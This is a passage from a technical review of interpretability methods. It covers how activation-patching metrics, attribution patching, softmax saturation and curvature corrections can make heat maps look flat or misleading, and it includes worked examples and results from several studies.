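| C | 8 | 0.9997 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On a colour scale from 0 to 1, the last column looks uniform. The slope of the curve is $p(1-p)$, which is about 135 times smaller at 8 than at 3, so the same change in the logits barely changes the probability once the model is confident. The equal values are accurate about whether the model will answer "Paris" but misleading about which patch contributes most.

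The curve is just as flat at the bottom, where it can hide components that work against the correct answer, such as head 10 in layer 11 of GPT-2 small. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs on the sentences with two names, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Patching the head lowered it by 0.022, too little to pass their threshold of two standard deviations from the mean effect. The head's effect was clear when they measured logit difference instead. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and neither of the two known negative heads was visible.

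Probability can also exaggerate a peak. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda added up the patching effects over all layers. After token replacement, the total for the last subject token was 4.33 times as large as for the middle subject tokens by probability, but only 1.22 times as large by logit difference. The same patches therefore gave a peaked map by probability and a nearly level one by logit difference. A likely cause is that probability does not rise linearly with logit difference. Starting from a logit difference of −4, a gain of 1 raises the probability by 0.03 and a gain of 4 raises it by 0.48, so a gain four times as large in logits is sixteen times as large in probability.

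Zhang and Nanda prefer logit difference, partly because it cancels the effect of a component that raises every name's logit equally. Later researchers often add other measures. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also reports the probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one, because this difference always lies between −1 and 1 and is easier to compare across prompts. But it saturates in the same way. The three patches above would score 0.905, 0.987 and 0.9993.

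*Inside VLM Chart Reading* compares the log probabilities of two complete answers, since a number may take up several tokens. For single-token answers this is exactly the logit difference, because the softmax denominator is the same for both and cancels:

$$\log P(\text{Paris}) - \log P(\text{Rome}) = z_{\text{Paris}} - z_{\text{Rome}}$$

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) calculates recovery separately for several measures, including a logit difference and the share of trials in which the most likely first token changes. A patch that almost changes the most likely token gets the same score on the second measure as a patch that does nothing. Reporting both measures helps readers distinguish a component with no effect from one whose effect is slightly too small to change that token.

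### Measuring effects when the model lacks the answer

All of these measures assume that the model gives the correct answer in the clean run. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model with four parallel residual streams instead of one, and studied which streams carry information that affects the next token. Only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts (0.3%) passed their check that the model knew the answer. On the others, the correct token would usually have had a low probability with or without a patch, so a probability map would have been close to zero throughout because the model didn't know the answer.

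They instead measured the KL divergence between the model's original and patched predictions, which registers a change in any token's predicted probability. The resulting map was uneven. Streams 0 and 2 were more sensitive to patching than streams 1 and 3, and stream 2 stayed sensitive well into the middle layers.

This choice makes the experiment work but changes what the scores mean. The divergence is never negative, and it rises whether a patch moves the prediction towards the right answer, a wrong one or nonsense. Zhang and Nanda instead take the KL divergence between the clean and corrupted predictions and subtract the divergence that remains after the patch, so a harmful patch gets a negative score. Both versions take the whole vocabulary into account. Divergence from the unpatched prediction also understates weak effects, because for small changes it grows with the square of the change.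 A patch half as strong gets about a quarter of the score, so the weaker cells look uniformly close to zero.

### Clipping, scaling, rounding and shared scores

Clipping recoveries to a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, can make different scores equal after they have been measured. StableLM-2's three mean recoveries were all above 1, so clipping would have made them identical and removed the evidence that something was wrong. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* leaves its recoveries unclipped and confirms that the gap between the two unpatched runs was at least 0.000001 in every sample. This rules out division by zero, but small gaps can still produce unstable ratios.

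The denominator can also affect how peaked a map looks. In tests of GPT-J on arithmetic, Zhang and Nanda tried an earlier study's measure, which divides the gain in probability by the corrupted run's probability. A gain of 0.01 counts as 0.1 if that probability is 0.1, and as 10 if it is 0.001. After token replacement, that probability was usually tiny, and the map had an extremely pronounced peak.

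Dividing every score in a map by the largest one can make moderate effects look weak and tiny effects look strong. The first feed-forward block in GPT-2 strongly affects the output on any task, which is why Zhang and Nanda disregard the high scores in the first three layers of their maps. If such a cell scores 2.0 and three middle layers score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, division reduces the middle layers to 0.025, 0.05 and 0.10, and all three look pale. If every score in a map lies between 0.001 and 0.002, division stretches them to between 0.5 and 1, and a map with almost no effects seems to have strong ones. Giving each panel of a figure its own colour scale has the same effect without an explicit division step, while using a single scale for all panels can make the weaker ones look blank.

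A score of 1 means different things under different normalisations. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that rate responses, normalises effects so that 1.0 means the patch has removed all of the model's preference for one response, whereas a recovery score of 1 means full restoration. Rounding can also make different values look equal. To one decimal place, the probabilities 0.953, 0.993 and 0.9997 are all 1.0.

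Tokens can also look equal because an experimenter patched them as a group and coloured each one with the group's score. *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, for example, patches the image tokens of a selected region together, so its score describes the whole region and cannot be used to rank the tokens inside it.

A similar grouping occurs when researchers estimate how much a training example influenced a model. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, show how one such score for a pair of texts breaks down over their tokens. For a linear layer, let $a_t$ be the layer's input at token $t$ of one text and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss at its output, with $a'_s$ and $g'_s$ the same quantities at token $s$ of the other text. The score is

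$$\sum_t \sum_s (a_t \cdot a'_s)(g_t \cdot g'_s)$$

Keeping the terms for each token separate gives token-level scores. When the terms are added together, positive and negative ones may cancel, so a low total does not show that every token had little influence.

### Averages over prompts and concepts

Averaging flattens a heat map when the important position varies between prompts. If four prompts each depend entirely on a different one of four tokens, the average is 0.25 in every cell, although no prompt has a score of 0.25 anywhere.

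Meng and colleagues lined up their prompts by the role of each token, such as the last token of the subject, which prevents much of this. The decisive token still varied between prompts. For "Windows Media Player" it was "Windows", for "Mitsubishi Electric" it was "Mitsubishi", and for "Madame de Montesson" the title "Madame" seemed to matter most. The average probability of the correct answer was 8.47% in the corrupted run. It rose to 23.6% when they chose the best window of feed-forward blocks separately for each prompt, and to 15.0% at the best fixed position and layer, gains of about 15.1 and 6.5 points. Some of the difference comes from selection, since picking the highest of many noisy values favours some that are high by chance, but the average map clearly understates how concentrated the effect is in individual prompts.

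A larger sample does not solve this problem, because a precise mean can still describe hardly any of the cases behind it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies models that can sometimes tell when researchers have added a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to the residual stream. Its main results average over 500 concepts, usually with 100 trials for each. Samples this large make random error small, but not as small as the number of trials suggests, because trials on the same concept resemble one another. If the standard deviation across concepts is 0.35, the standard error of a mean over 500 of them is about 0.016, and running more trials per concept will not bring it below that.

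The study's detection rates are an example. Gemma3-27B reported the added vector in 38.2% of trials on average, but the rate was zero for 63 concepts and at least 90% for 55. An intervention that raised the rate for one group and lowered it for the other could leave the mean unchanged.

Some maps in the study avoid this by giving each concept its own row and each layer its own column. The feed-forward block in layer 45 has a strong positive score for nearly every concept, so an average would represent it well. Layer 38, the first after the added vector, has positive scores for only some concepts, so an average would make it look the same as a layer with a modest effect on all of them. Each cell in these maps is still a sum over all the features that the researchers extracted from a layer's activity, so opposing contributions within a layer can cancel out.

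### What to report with a flat map

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for methods that divide a prediction among input features. Researchers using it would state what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference input, the path from it to the actual input, the distribution of any perturbations, and the rule for conserving relevance. Sarpong and Commey base their case partly on an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

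Their survey largely leaves out research on the internal components of networks, so the checklist needs some adapting for patching. The corrupted prompt serves as the reference, and its description should include the strength of any noise and the tokens it affects. The description of the patch should likewise specify which vector or block is patched, at which positions, and over how many layers.

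Reporting the output of both unpatched runs matters most when a map is faint everywhere. Meng and colleagues published theirs, so a reader can work out that their feed-forward peak of 6.6 points recovers about 0.35 of the available effect. Without those figures, 6.6 points could be nearly all of that effect or a small part of it. The number of prompts that failed a knowledge check also needs reporting, because a map of only the 65 prompts that passed would describe a very different sample from a map of all 21,919.

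A report should give the formula for the heat map's scores, any clipping or rescaling, the limits of the colour scale and the rule for aligning tokens across prompts. Publishing the unrounded scores for each prompt would let others undo most of these steps. A claim that the scores are equal should also include a margin. If each cell has a 95% confidence interval of ±0.1, a map with values between 0.45 and 0.55 is compatible with identical effects, but also with differences larger than any it displays. An interval for the difference between the highest and lowest cells, adjusted for choosing those cells after seeing the results, would show how unequal the effects could still be.

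## Near-zero scores for keys and queries when attention is saturated

Attribution patching can give a key or query a score near zero even when actually patching it reverses the model's answer. The softmax that produces the attention weights causes this error. Kramár and colleagues identified the problem when they compared gradient estimates with exact patching in Pythia language models, and they developed a corrected method, AtP\*.

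### The gradient for two positions

Suppose a head at "in" attends to only two positions, "Tower" and "is". The head's query and the two keys give match scores $z_1$ and $z_2$, the scaled dot products that go into the softmax. The weight on "Tower" is

$$s = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)}}$$

and "is" gets the remaining $1-s$. Differentiating with respect to $z_1$ gives

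$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_1} = \frac{e^{z_1}e^{z_2}}{(e^{z_1}+e^{z_2})^2} = s(1-s)$$

This slope is at most 0.25, when the head splits its attention evenly, and it approaches zero as $s$ approaches 0 or 1.

Suppose the gap $z_1 - z_2$ is 10 in the clean run, and patching in a corrupted key at "Tower" moves it to −10. In the clean run, $s$ is 0.99995 and the slope is 0.000045. The gradient estimate of the change in $s$ is therefore −20 × 0.000045, or about −0.0009. The true change is about −1, because nearly all the attention moves to "is", so the estimate is about 1,100 times too small.

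The head's output is a weighted sum of the two values, so the error carries through to the attribution score. If moving all the attention to "is" lowers the logit difference by 8, the key at "Tower" gets a score of −0.007 instead of −8.

Other patches to the same head give different errors:

| Gap before patch | Gap after patch | Estimated change in $s$ | True change in $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | −0.0009 | −0.9999 |
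| 10 | 0 | −0.0005 | −0.5000 |
| 10 | 5 | −0.0002 | −0.0066 |
| 10 | 20 | +0.0005 | +0.00005 |
| 0 | −10 | −2.5 | −0.5000 |

A near-zero score for a saturated head can be accurate. When a patch moves the gap from 10 to 5 or to 20, the weight barely changes, so the score is about right. The estimate is badly wrong only if the patch moves the head out of the flat region where it started.

If attention starts evenly split, the estimate can instead be too large. An estimated change of −2.5, for example, is impossible for a weight between 0 and 1. Computing the gradient in the other run as well would therefore reveal the error for a patch that moves the gap from 10 to 0, because the estimate is tiny in one direction and huge in the other. It would not reveal the error for a patch that moves the gap from 10 to −10, because the slope is equally small at both ends.

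### Heads that attend to many positions

Real heads attend to more than two positions, but the formula still holds when a patch changes a single key. The other match scores stay fixed, so $z_2$ becomes the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) derives the general gradient. Let $a_j$ be the weight on position $j$, $v_j$ its value, $\bar v$ the weighted average of all the values, and $g$ the gradient of the output measure with respect to that average. Then

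$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j} = a_j\,(v_j - \bar v)\cdot g$$

A tiny $a_j$ makes the whole expression small. If $a_j$ is close to 1, the average $\bar v$ is almost the same as $v_j$, so the difference $v_j - \bar v$ is close to zero. This difference is also small when the head spreads its attention over positions with similar values, but the cause is then redundancy rather than saturation.

A change to the query moves all the match scores at once. *Echo* (2026) shows that the full matrix of derivatives for this case contains the factor $\text{diag}(a) - aa^\top$. Every entry of that factor goes to zero as one weight approaches 1. A saturated head therefore gives low gradients for its query and for all its keys, including those with near-zero weight.

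### Keys and queries missed in Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues tested this on a prompt that gives Barcelona as the city and asks for the country, with Beijing in the corrupted version. They scored the query, key, value and output of every attention head at every token position in Pythia-12B. They also patched each component to measure its exact effect on the log probability of "Spain", then compared the two rankings.

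Attribution patching gave low ranks to many components with large effects, especially keys and queries. For many of these keys and queries, the exact patch had greatly changed some attention weight, as expected if saturation caused the low ranks. Values and head outputs enter the computation after the softmax, so this error doesn't affect them.

The comparison covers ranks, and the study gives no evidence on how closely the estimates match the true effects in size. This limits what the comparison shows about flat maps, because a missed key ranked much lower than it should have, but its score was not necessarily close to zero.

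The researchers cared about ranks because they use attribution patching as a first pass and then actually patch the top-ranked components. The second step reveals inflated scores, but a component whose score is too low may never be patched.

Some low query scores are correct, because a head can compute the same query for both prompts. The researchers scored head outputs separately partly for this reason. A head with a high output score and near-zero key and query scores may be saturated, or it may attend to the same position in both prompts and pass on different information from there.

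### Recomputing the softmax exactly

The correction computes the softmax exactly and uses attribution patching's linear approximation only for what follows. For a query, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store its queries.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store the keys and attention weights.
3. Combine the corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax, which gives the weights that a real patch would produce.
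4. Subtract the clean weights.
5. Multiply each difference by the gradient of the output measure with respect to that weight, and add up the results.

In symbols, the estimate is

$$\hat I = \sum_j \left(a_j^{\text{patched}} - a_j^{\text{clean}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}$$

In the example above, the weight differences are −0.9999 for "Tower" and +0.9999 for "is". If the rest of the network responds linearly, the estimate is −8, which is correct.

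Keys need more work, because every later position can attend to the same key. The correction has to find the new weights for each of those queries and add up the effects. Doing this naively for all keys takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. The researchers avoid this by noting that a single changed key shifts the log-odds of its own weight by exactly the change in its match score, $\Delta z_t$:

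$$\log\frac{a_t^{\text{patched}}}{1-a_t^{\text{patched}}} = \log\frac{a_t}{1-a_t} + \Delta z_t$$

The other weights keep their proportions to one another, so the method only has to rescale them. This reduces the compute, which now grows with the square of the prompt length, and correcting all the keys and queries takes less compute than two ordinary runs of the model.

On the Barcelona prompt, this correction accounted for most of the reduction in missed attention components. It doesn't correct for nonlinearities later in the network. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the downstream network and needs a second-order correction, but they tested whole heads and neurons, not separate keys and queries.

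Integrated gradients are another remedy. *Beyond Patching* describes a version that follows a straight line from the corrupted embeddings to the clean ones. In the two-position example, the average slope over gaps from 10 to −10 is 0.05, and multiplying it by −20 gives the correct change of −1. This method handles saturation anywhere in the network, but it needs a gradient calculation for each point on the path.

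On sentences with two names, the AtP\* ranking looked notably worse when Kramár and colleagues patched clean activations into the corrupted run, which is the direction used for recovery scores. They had no satisfactory explanation for this.

### Cancellation between direct and indirect effects

A component can also get a false near-zero score when its direct and indirect effects are large but nearly cancel. The direct effect goes straight to the output through the residual stream, while the indirect effects pass through later layers, which may push the output the other way.

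Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a true total of +1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

AtP\* handles this with a procedure called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the $L$ layers, each time setting the gradient through that layer's contribution to zero. It then combines the absolute values of the resulting estimates $\hat I_\ell$:

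$$\hat c = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}|\hat I_\ell|$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because dropping the component's own layer removes its effect entirely.

In a 24-layer model, the component above might be in layer 5, with its whole indirect effect passing through layer 9. Dropping layer 9 then leaves an estimate of 10, dropping layer 5 leaves 0, and dropping any of the other 22 layers leaves 0.1. The combined score is 12.2/23, or 0.53, which is much closer to the true effect of 1.

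GradDrop can also raise a score that should be zero. If the direct and indirect effects were +10 and −10, the component would still get 10/23, or 0.43. A high GradDrop score is therefore a reason to patch the component, but it doesn't measure the component's effect.

The evidence that cancellation caused the observed misses is weak. For the three most badly missed neurons that GradDrop corrected, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect and got 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median ratio among components with any direct effect was 0.77. The first two ratios imply strong cancellation, since a direct effect 5.35 times the total requires an opposing indirect effect at least 4.35 times the total. The third neuron had no direct effect to cancel, so its low score must have come from something else, perhaps two indirect paths with opposite signs.

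Cancellation also tends to depend on the prompt pair, so GradDrop is less useful for averages over many pairs. For such averages, the researchers recommend using only the softmax correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

A later test on neurons found little benefit even for single prompts. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, ranked the neurons of Gemma-2-9B with and without GradDrop, then patched the top-ranked ones exactly. These are the remaining errors, as a share of the total true effect:

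| Task | Plain ranking | Ranking with GradDrop |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with two names | 1.292% | 1.286% |
| Factual completion | 1.725% | 1.721% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.909% | 0.898% |

GradDrop also took longer on all three tasks. However, it is meant to recover one or two badly missed neurons, and doing so would hardly change an average over thousands.

Zhang and colleagues got a larger improvement by patching 64 neurons chosen from across the ranking and adding the median of their errors to every unmeasured estimate. The remaining errors on the same prompts were 0.952%, 1.230% and 0.723%. This works because errors on a single prompt often share a sign, so many near-zero scores can be off in the same direction.

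### Bounding what the ranking missed

Since no correction catches everything, Kramár and colleagues also provide a test of how large a missed effect could be. They set aside the components with the highest AtP\* scores, 1,024 of them in their examples, and patch random subsets of the rest. Each of these remaining components enters a subset with a small probability, such as 3%, and a single run patches the whole subset.

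After many runs, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain a given component with that of the subsets that don't. If effects add, the other components contribute equally to both averages, and the difference estimates that component's effect. Every run provides information about every component, so the test takes far less compute than patching them one by one.

They then use a one-sided t-test to find the smallest effect size that the data can rule out. Suppose the difference for one key is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.1. With many samples, the test rules out an effect larger than 0.05 + 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.28, at 99% confidence. The highest such limit among the components is the bound for the whole group.

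In one example, on a single prompt pair, the test detected the largest missed component fairly early. In another, which covered many prompt pairs and had no large misses, the bound kept falling with more samples. When a map shows low scores everywhere, the bound gives them a margin of error, which the gradient estimates alone can't provide.

The bound applies to patches of one component at a time, so it may not cover redundant keys. Suppose patching two such keys together lowers the logit difference by 8. At a sampling rate of 3%, only 3% of the subsets that contain one key also contain the other, so the estimate for each key is about −0.24. The test also assumes the subset effects are roughly normally distributed.

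### When a small attention weight becomes large

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, calculate how far a match score has to move before a small attention weight becomes large. The log-odds equation above gives the answer. Raising a weight from $a$ to one half requires the match score to rise by

$$\log\frac{1-a}{a} \approx \log\frac{1}{a}$$

A position with an attention weight of 0.01 needs its score to rise by about 4.6, and one with a weight of 0.001 needs a rise of about 6.9. In the two-position example, "is" starts with a weight of 0.000045, so its threshold is 10. The patch moves the score gap by 20.

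This helps separate correct near-zero attribution scores from false ones. If a patch moves the match score by much less than $\log(1/a)$, the attention weight stays small and a low attribution score is reasonable. If the patch moves the match score past that threshold, the gradient at the starting point gives almost no information about the result.

Tanyel and Ayvaz were interested in the threshold because a trained patch can cross it when an ordinary one does not. They compared copying a whole residual-stream vector with copying only its component along one direction, which was trained to change the answer as much as possible. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review containing the word "cherished". Copying the whole vector at that word in layer 10 produced 0.09 of the change caused by replacing the entire review, while copying only the component along the trained direction produced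 0.86. When they held all later attention weights at their original values, the effect of the trained direction fell to 0.09. The low score was accurate for the whole-vector patch, but a different change at the same position could still redirect attention and change the answer.

They ran the same frozen-attention test on 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region, across many tasks and six models with up to about a billion parameters. With attention frozen, whole-vector patching kept 0.90 of its summed effect, so most of that effect travelled through the values that heads passed along, using attention patterns already present in the unpatched run. A method that missed every change in attention weights would have lost only about a tenth of the total. In this setting, then, saturated attention can't explain a residual-stream map that is faint throughout.

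Single cells could still depend heavily on attention, because cells with large effects contribute most to a sum. The models were also small, and each patch covered only the last token of a region. The figure of 0.90 sets no limit for maps of keys and queries, because those vectors affect the output only by changing attention weights, and freezing the weights would remove their entire effect.

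## Detecting unreliable gradient scores from curvature

AtP\* helps when researchers already know which nonlinearity causes the error. A more general check uses curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. If the gradient changes quickly as an activation moves towards its patched value, a straight-line estimate is likely to be wrong. Zhang and Wang used this idea to derive a score that flags doubtful estimates and a formula that corrects them. The correction works well for many attention heads and neurons. On a saturated softmax, however, the score flags the estimate but applying the correction once barely improves it.

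### The second-order term

Let $a$ be an activation, $\delta$ the change that a patch makes to it, and $m$ the output measure. Taylor's theorem splits the effect of the patch into three parts:

$$m(a+\delta) - m(a) = \nabla m \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi$$

The first part is the attribution-patching estimate, $\hat\Delta$. The second depends on the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of $m$ with respect to the activation. The remainder $\Phi$ is at most $L\|\delta\|^3/6$, where $L$ is an upper bound on how fast the curvature changes along the path of the patch.

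The reliability score compares the second part with the first:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|}$$

The score is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the estimate, so an estimate of 2 with a curvature term of 0.2 scores 0.1. At a score of 1, the curvature term is as large as the estimate and can double it or cancel it. A near-zero estimate can get a high score even if its error is tiny, so Zhang and Wang recommend checking the absolute size of the error in such cases. Their procedure always flags an estimate of exactly zero.

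For a residual-stream vector with 4,096 entries, $H$ has almost 17 million entries, but the formula needs only the product $H\delta$. One backward pass gives the gradient, and differentiating $\nabla m \cdot \delta$ in a second pass gives $H\delta$. The single-step correction adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$ to the original estimate.

If the patch is large, the remainder can outweigh both other terms. The multi-step correction divides the patch into $K$ equal steps and recalculates the gradient and curvature at the start of each one:

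$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla m(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_k)\,\delta\right], \qquad a_k = a + \frac{k}{K}\delta$$

The upper bound on the remaining error is proportional to $1/K^2$, so five steps reduce it to 1/25 of its one-step value. The error itself can still rise from one value of $K$ to the next.

### Results on five model families

Zhang and Wang tested the method on GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences with two names, factual statements, and date ranges that need a later year. Zhang and Wang swapped names in the first task and replaced the token at position 3 with a random one in the other two. They used the log probability of the correct next token as the output measure and computed the true effects with exact activation patching.

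For the main comparison, they took the five components with the largest true effects and divided the average error by the range of true effects. These are some of the results:

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, two names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, two names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
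| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual completion | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error because the patch was too large for the expansion. The factual results are harder to explain. On Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients with ten points along each head's own patch left an error of 40.57%, almost the same as the five-step correction did. Both methods should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. That they agree on a wrong value suggests either that the output changes abruptly between the sampled points or that the exact patches made a slightly different change.

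The typical head is much easier to estimate than the most important heads. Across all attention heads, the median error before correction was between 4.1% and 7.4% in the four models with full results, and one correction step reduced it by 72% to 90%. The correction also lowered the mean absolute error on 49 pairs of factual prompts like the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum pair, by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M.

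On sentences with two names, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so it almost disappeared from the heat map. Its reliability score was 1.32. The corrected estimate was 0.404, which moved the head up to 12th but still missed almost half of the effect.

To save compute, the researchers propose correcting only components whose reliability score reaches a threshold. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 7.0% of components in Pythia-410M, 14.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19.0% in Gemma-2-2B. Correcting them lowered the median error by 10.1%, 23.9% and 30.1%, respectively. The gains are modest partly because correcting a small minority of estimates barely changes the median.

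In a separate test on 3,600 heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged 40% of components. It caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate. The share flagged may be higher here because the sample included neurons, whose gradient estimates were often much worse than those for heads. In most models, detection was far better once the researchers excluded the quarter of components with the smallest true effects. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, particularly where the effects are small.

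### Curvature on a softmax plateau

In the two-position example, a patch to the key at "Tower" moves the gap between the match scores from 10 to −10. The attention weight on "Tower", $s$, falls from almost 1 to almost 0, while the gradient estimate of the change is only −0.0009. The second derivative of $s$ with respect to the gap is

$$s'' = s(1-s)(1-2s)$$

At a gap of 10, the second derivative is −0.0000454, about the same size as the slope. The curvature term is therefore ½ × 20² × (−0.0000454), or −0.0091. This is ten times the size of the gradient estimate, so the reliability score is 10, far above the threshold of 0.3.

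The corrected estimate is −0.0009 − 0.0091 = −0.0100, which is 1% of the true change. If moving all the attention lowers the logit difference by 8, the correction improves the key's score from −0.007 to −0.08. On a heat map with a scale from −8 to 8, both values look like zero. On a plateau, the slope stays near zero over a long stretch, so the curvature must be near zero there too.

More steps eventually solve the problem, but not steadily:

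| Steps | Estimated change in $s$ | Share of true change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.010 | 1% |
| 2 | −2.503 | 250% |
| 3 | −0.445 | 44% |
| 4 | −1.317 | 132% |
| 5 | −0.860 | 86% |
| 10 | −1.002 | 100% |

With two steps, the second starts at a gap of 0, where the slope is steepest. Multiplying that slope of 0.25 by a step of −10 gives −2.5, and the curvature there is zero, so the curvature term doesn't correct it. With five steps, the calculation samples gaps of 10, 6, 2, −2 and −6. The curvature terms at 2 and −2 are −0.64 and +0.64, which cancel. Using only the gradients at those five points also gives −0.860, so nearly all of the improvement comes from measuring the slope at new points.

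Curvature contributes more if the patch stops at the steepest point. For a patch from 10 to 0, five gradients alone recover 50% of the change, and adding the curvature terms raises this to 90%.

The reliability score also distinguishes poorly between false zeros and correct ones. On the plateau, it is about half the size of the change in the gap, whether the gap grows or shrinks. A patch that moves the gap from 10 to 0 halves the attention weight and scores 5. A patch from 10 to 20 also scores 5, although it changes the weight by only 0.00005. The gradient estimate for the second patch is ten times too large, but both the estimate and the actual change are negligible.

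The reliability score can be zero, its best value, even when the gradient estimate is badly wrong. For example, if attention starts evenly split and the patch moves the gap from 0 to −10, the gradient estimate is −2.5 but the true change is −0.5. The score is zero because the curvature at the starting point is zero. The whole error is in the remainder, which the score leaves out.

### Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution

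Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that second-order methods still provide information where gradients vanish. This is true at a turning point, but false on a plateau for the reason above. For example, $f(x) = x^2$ has a turning point at $x = 0$, where the slope is zero but the second derivative is 2. Another example is the KL divergence from an unperturbed prediction, whose gradient is also zero.

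Their own examples are plateaus. One is $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at the point (0, 0). The function is constant around that point, so its gradient and second derivatives are all zero. The other is the smooth function $\log(1+e^z)$ at very negative $z$. At $z = -10$, its first and second derivatives are both about 0.000045. Moving to $z = 2$ raises the output by 2.13, but the first- and second-order terms together predict a rise of 0.004.

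HETA gives each input token $i$ a score of

$$M_i(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ is a weight based on attention, $I_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token, and $S_i$ measures curvature, or how sharply the output bends around the input. $S_i$ would be close to zero for a token on a plateau. The method calculates $S_i$ by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors of plus and minus ones and averaging the absolute size of the results. Unlike the correction for attribution patching, $S_i$ does not use the actual change to the token or keep the direction of its effect.

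$I_i$ can detect such a token, because masking it is a large change that may move the input off the plateau. HETA may therefore score saturated tokens correctly, but this would be due to masking rather than curvature. The attention weight $M_i$ could still suppress the score of a token that receives almost no attention in the original run.

In the reported tests on GPT-J, Phi-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, HETA beat nine other methods on every main measure. On one dataset with GPT-J, it scored 10.3 on a measure of faithfulness, against 2.05 for the next best method. It led by only 0.01 in a standard test that deletes tokens in order of importance, scoring 0.60 against 0.59 for an earlier method called GiLOT and 0.52 for integrated gradients.

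One set of reported scores doesn't match the metric's definition. Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 passages that join part of a story to a science text containing the answer to a question. They scale each method's token scores to sum to one, then subtract the share on the story from the share on the relevant science words. The result cannot exceed 1, yet HETA's reported averages run from 4.25 to 5.10, and four of the other methods also score above 2. Either the researchers rescaled the scores and the definition doesn't mention it, or the numbers are wrong.

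The tests of separate components give little support to the claim about flat regions. With only the curvature term, agreement with the labelled evidence was 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.82 for the masking term and 0.89 for the full method. Curvature alone was also the least stable under small changes to the input. Removing it from the full method lowered performance, but by less than removing either of the other two parts. None of these tests measured tokens with vanishing gradients separately, so curvature may have helped mainly with tokens that are not on a plateau.

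### Correction from exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues proposed an alternative in October 2026, four months after the curvature method. It patches 64 neurons exactly and adds the median error of their estimates to the estimates for the unmeasured neurons. Two of the three researchers had also developed the curvature method, so their comparison of the two methods is not independent, though it makes the curvature method look worse.

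The full procedure patches 256 neurons in each layer. It sorts the neurons into eight groups by the size of their gradient estimates, draws the 64 evenly from those groups, and spends the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. These are the results for factual completion in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons in each layer:

| Method | Remaining error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
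| Attribution patching | 1.828% | 0.28 |
| Curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.758% | 18.70 |
| Exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.725% | 1.29 |
| Exact patching plus median correction | 1.230% | 1.30 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 53.43 |

Correcting 256 neurons by curvature took more than a third as long as patching all 14,336. In a timing test on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches. Zhang and colleagues selected neurons for correction by the size of their estimates, so the comparison does not test the reliability score. But it suggests that patching a flagged component is usually a better use of compute than correcting it.

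The curvature method looks much cheaper in Zhang and Wang, where it takes 2.2 seconds per prompt on Pythia-410M, compared with 0.8 for plain attribution patching. Part of the reason is that they describe a way to process all components together and then separate out each one's share of $H\delta$. For component $i$, that share is

$$\delta_i^\top (H\delta)_i = \delta_i^\top H_{ii}\delta_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\delta_j$$

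Only the first term applies when component $i$ is patched alone. The others describe interactions between components that change together, and they can be large. When Zhang and colleagues included all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on sentences with two names, for the median head the combined size of these interactions was about 77 times its own curvature.

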